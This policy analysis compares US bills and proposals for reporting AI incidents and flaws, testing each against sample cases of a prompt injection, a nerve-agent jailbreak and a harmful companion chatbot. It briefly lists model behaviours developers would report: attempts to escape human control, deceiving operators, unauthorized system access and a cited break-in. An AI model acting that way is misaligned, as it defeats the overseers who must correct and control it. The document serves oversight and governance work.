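In September 2024 Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) with one Republican and one Democratic cosponsor. The bill distinguished AI security incidents from AI safety incidents but defined neither term. NIST would have asked companies, academics, nonprofits and agencies to agree on definitions and to assess whether voluntary tracking of "substantial" incidents was worth the cost. NIST would have had up to three years to report to Congress. The bill would not have created a database of incidents.

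The bill was firmer about security, directing NIST to start including AI security vulnerabilities in the National Vulnerability Database as far as practicable, if Congress provided the money. Ross's definition of a vulnerability closely followed NIST's glossary and counted a situation that "may accidentally trigger a vulnerability" as a threat source. Read literally, this could cover Report D, since weeks of conversation with a depressed user might accidentally trigger a weakness in the chatbot's controls. But NIST probably would not have included such a case in a security database.

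The bill cleared a House committee five days after Ross introduced it, according to CyberScoop's *House panel moves bill that adds AI systems to National Vulnerability Database* (2024). It went no further, and AGORA lists it as defunct.

### A common form and a center to route reports

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, a safe harbor for outside researchers who test AI systems in good faith, and a center that would route one report to every affected developer. NIST had recommended a similar safe harbor in draft AI 800-1, but under that draft, each company would receive its own reports.

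Suppose the researcher in Report C finds that the jailbreak works on five companies' models. Without a center, the researcher has to find each company's disclosure policy, fill in its form and perhaps argue with its support desk. A center would require only one form and might also alert companies whose models the researcher never tested.

The proposal suits Report B for the same reason, if several assistants obey hidden instructions in emails. It suits Report D less well. A researcher could reproduce the chatbot's flaw and report it, but a grieving family may not know which version of the model was running or how to reproduce a conversation that lasted for weeks. They would need a simpler form and help from someone at the center.

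Companies could adopt the form and the safe harbor without waiting for Congress. A federal agency, a university or a nonprofit could host the center, but competing developers would need to trust the host.

### Ross's 2026 bill

On June 18, 2026, Ross introduced a successor, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), with Representatives Hurd and Beyer. The new title replaced "incident" with "flaw". An incident is an event, such as a user's hospitalization, while a flaw is the tendency in the chatbot that contributed to it.

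Ross's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), the version that went to the committee, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. The definition does not require "malicious intent or related harm". Reports B, C and D fit this definition, and Report A fits if the poisoned package is part of an AI system.

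NIST would have to develop a voluntary national database of flaws or adapt an existing one, in consultation with outside groups. It could run the database itself or choose universities or research institutions to do so. It would work with industry, academics and others on criteria for including flaws, ways to rank their severity, and norms for when to make them public. For incidents, NIST would only convene discussions about a possible tracking process, as in the 2024 bill. The database could therefore include the chatbot's tendency to encourage self-starvation, but there might be no official count of the people it harmed until a tracking process was set up.

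The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of those bills, which presumably include this one, had reached the House floor. It is unclear whether the bill has advanced since then. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, Ross will have to reintroduce it.

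### Compulsory reports in the frontier AI bills

Other bills would require developers of the most powerful models to report incidents to the Commerce Department. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted incident reporting requirements for such developers, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced one of the federal bills on June 25, as PYMNTS reported in *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Under Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The developers of those models would have seven days to report:

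- behavior suggesting that a model is trying to escape human control, deceive its operators or get into systems without permission
- theft of model weights, or a credible attempt at it
- abilities that could seriously help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, nuclear or other weapons
- an unprompted ability to speed up AI research in ways that could have serious security implications.

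The Commerce Department could add other subjects related to serious harm. Developers would also have to report dangerous near misses that ended well only by luck, for example because a user lacked the skill or the intention to cause harm. Report C closely matches this description if the instructions would have really helped someone who could not otherwise make a nerve agent. A developer could not dismiss the jailbreak on the grounds that the user was only curious.

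Moran's proposal would give developers more protection than they have now. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and governments could not use it to regulate or punish that developer, except to enforce the reporting rules. The 2015 Act offers somewhat similar protections, but only for cyber threat information. Under the proposal, a developer that failed to report could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day.

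The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four others in July, would give developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department. There are four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and no one was testing for it.

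A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Report C would not count unless the nerve agent instructions contributed to harm on that scale. This clause would not require the developer to report the jailbreak itself. A chatbot that harmed 60 users in 60 separate conversations would probably not count either, because the threshold applies to a single incident.

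Members of the public could also use the confidential channel to report critical safety incidents, which would make it more open than most federal channels so far. The Commerce Department would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review one from the public.

Both bills would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Moran's bill exempts behavior that a test was designed to elicit and that does not indicate how the model would act in normal use. OpenAI might have argued that the behavior occurred in an evaluation, but an attack on an outside company would be hard to fit within that exemption.

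The July bill was referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff has also proposed the MONITOR Act, and three House members have written a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes all three proposals as ways to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. It is unclear how much of the July reporting system remains in the revised FRONTIER Act, or how far the other two would require incident reports.

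Testing alone would miss problems that appear only when people use a model. In *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a Biometric Update article about an earlier Senate proposal, Daniel Ho of Stanford said that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough". He urged lawmakers to combine it with reports of adverse events.

### How the proposals treat the four sample reports

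| Proposal | A. Poisoned package | B. Prompt injection | C. Nerve agent jailbreak | D. Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NTIA registry (2024)** | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
| **Secure AI Act (2024)** | Yes, if the stolen keys let someone manipulate an AI system | Yes, as a security incident | Yes, as a safety incident | Yes, if NIST found the risk material |
| **Ross bill (2024)** | Possibly, as a vulnerability | Yes, as a vulnerability | Left to later discussions | Left to later discussions |
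| **Longpre and colleagues (2025)** | Better suited to ordinary software channels | Yes | Yes, routed to every affected developer | Possible, but hard for a family to document |
| **Ross bill (2026)** | Yes, if the package is part of an AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a flaw |
| **Moran bill (2026)** | Only if the keys exposed model weights | Unlikely | Yes, if the model gave real help | No, unless the Commerce Department added it |
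| **FRONTIER Act (July 2026)** | Only if the thief gained access to model weights | No | Only after large-scale harm | No |

### Would trivial reports flood a register?

Millions of people use chatbots and many get answers they dislike, so a register that accepted every complaint could fill up with reports of rude replies and incorrect recipes. Even CERT/CC, which deals mostly with ordinary software flaws, turns away some valid cases.

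All the bills have a filter, such as "material" risk, "substantial" incidents or limits on which models count. The filter in the Secure AI Act is the most useful for a broad register because NIST would have applied it after receiving a report. NIST could have kept a minor complaint out of the public database and still noticed when 300 similar ones arrived, a pattern it could miss if the filter discouraged people from reporting.

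Neither the Secure AI Act nor Ross's 2026 bill sets aside money for analysts to read the complaints, and without analysts a database could soon fill with unverified stories. The risk of receiving too many complaints is therefore a good reason to fund a register properly and start with serious injuries, but it does little to justify accepting only security flaws.

### Can anyone define "harmful" neutrally?

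The dispute over "woke AI" shows how political the definition of a bad output can become. If a register accepted reports of any harmful answer, each administration could tell NIST which complaints to count.

The FRONTIER Act's criteria of deaths, serious injuries and dollar amounts leave less room for politics, but they exclude almost every harm that an ordinary user would report. The Secure AI Act's "physical or psychological harm" covers far more, though "psychological harm" could mean anything from a suicide attempt to taking offense.

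Ross's 2026 definition replaces the word with a test of whether the system allowed a violation of a policy. This works well if the developer has published a rule against encouraging eating disorders, but less well if it hasn't, because someone must then decide what its "implicit" policy is. A careless company could also appear to have fewer flaws than a strict one.

Even narrow terms can take years to define. In comments on another proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares defining "critical safety incident" to defining a reportable incident under the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which was still not settled four years after the law passed.

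A register limited at first to death, injury and serious illness would avoid most of the political disputes. People could still disagree about whether the chatbot in D caused the user's illness, but doctors and engineers can investigate that question. The register would leave out the hiring model that marks down women, so it would not satisfy people who want it to cover discrimination.

### Who warns the other developers?

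The case for a center that routes reports is strongest for jailbreaks, because one technique can work on several companies' models.

A public database would be open to attackers as well as to every developer. The Secure AI Act would have protected the identities of people affected by an incident, but it set no period for developers to fix a jailbreak before NIST described it publicly. Ross's 2026 bill leaves the timing of disclosure to norms that NIST would help develop. The reporting clauses of Moran's bill and the July FRONTIER Act do not require the Commerce Department to warn other developers, although Moran's bill would let the department use reports to prevent risks to public safety.

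A jailbreak that a private center sends to 20 companies is more likely to leak than one sent to a single company. The center could reduce this risk by first sending developers a test that shows whether their models are vulnerable, then giving the full method only to those whose models are.

### Does harm without an attacker need a federal home?

CISA had practical reasons for limiting its playbook to security. The courts, the Federal Trade Commission and the Food and Drug Administration already deal with some kinds of harm, and a new register could duplicate their work. A company might also share less with the government if it expected its reports to be used in court.

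Courts and consumer agencies mainly decide whether a company broke the law. They are less suited to noticing that three companies' chatbots give the same dangerous advice after several weeks of conversation, especially if each family believes its case is unique. A lawsuit might win one family compensation, but the settlement might prevent engineers at the other two companies from seeing the transcripts.
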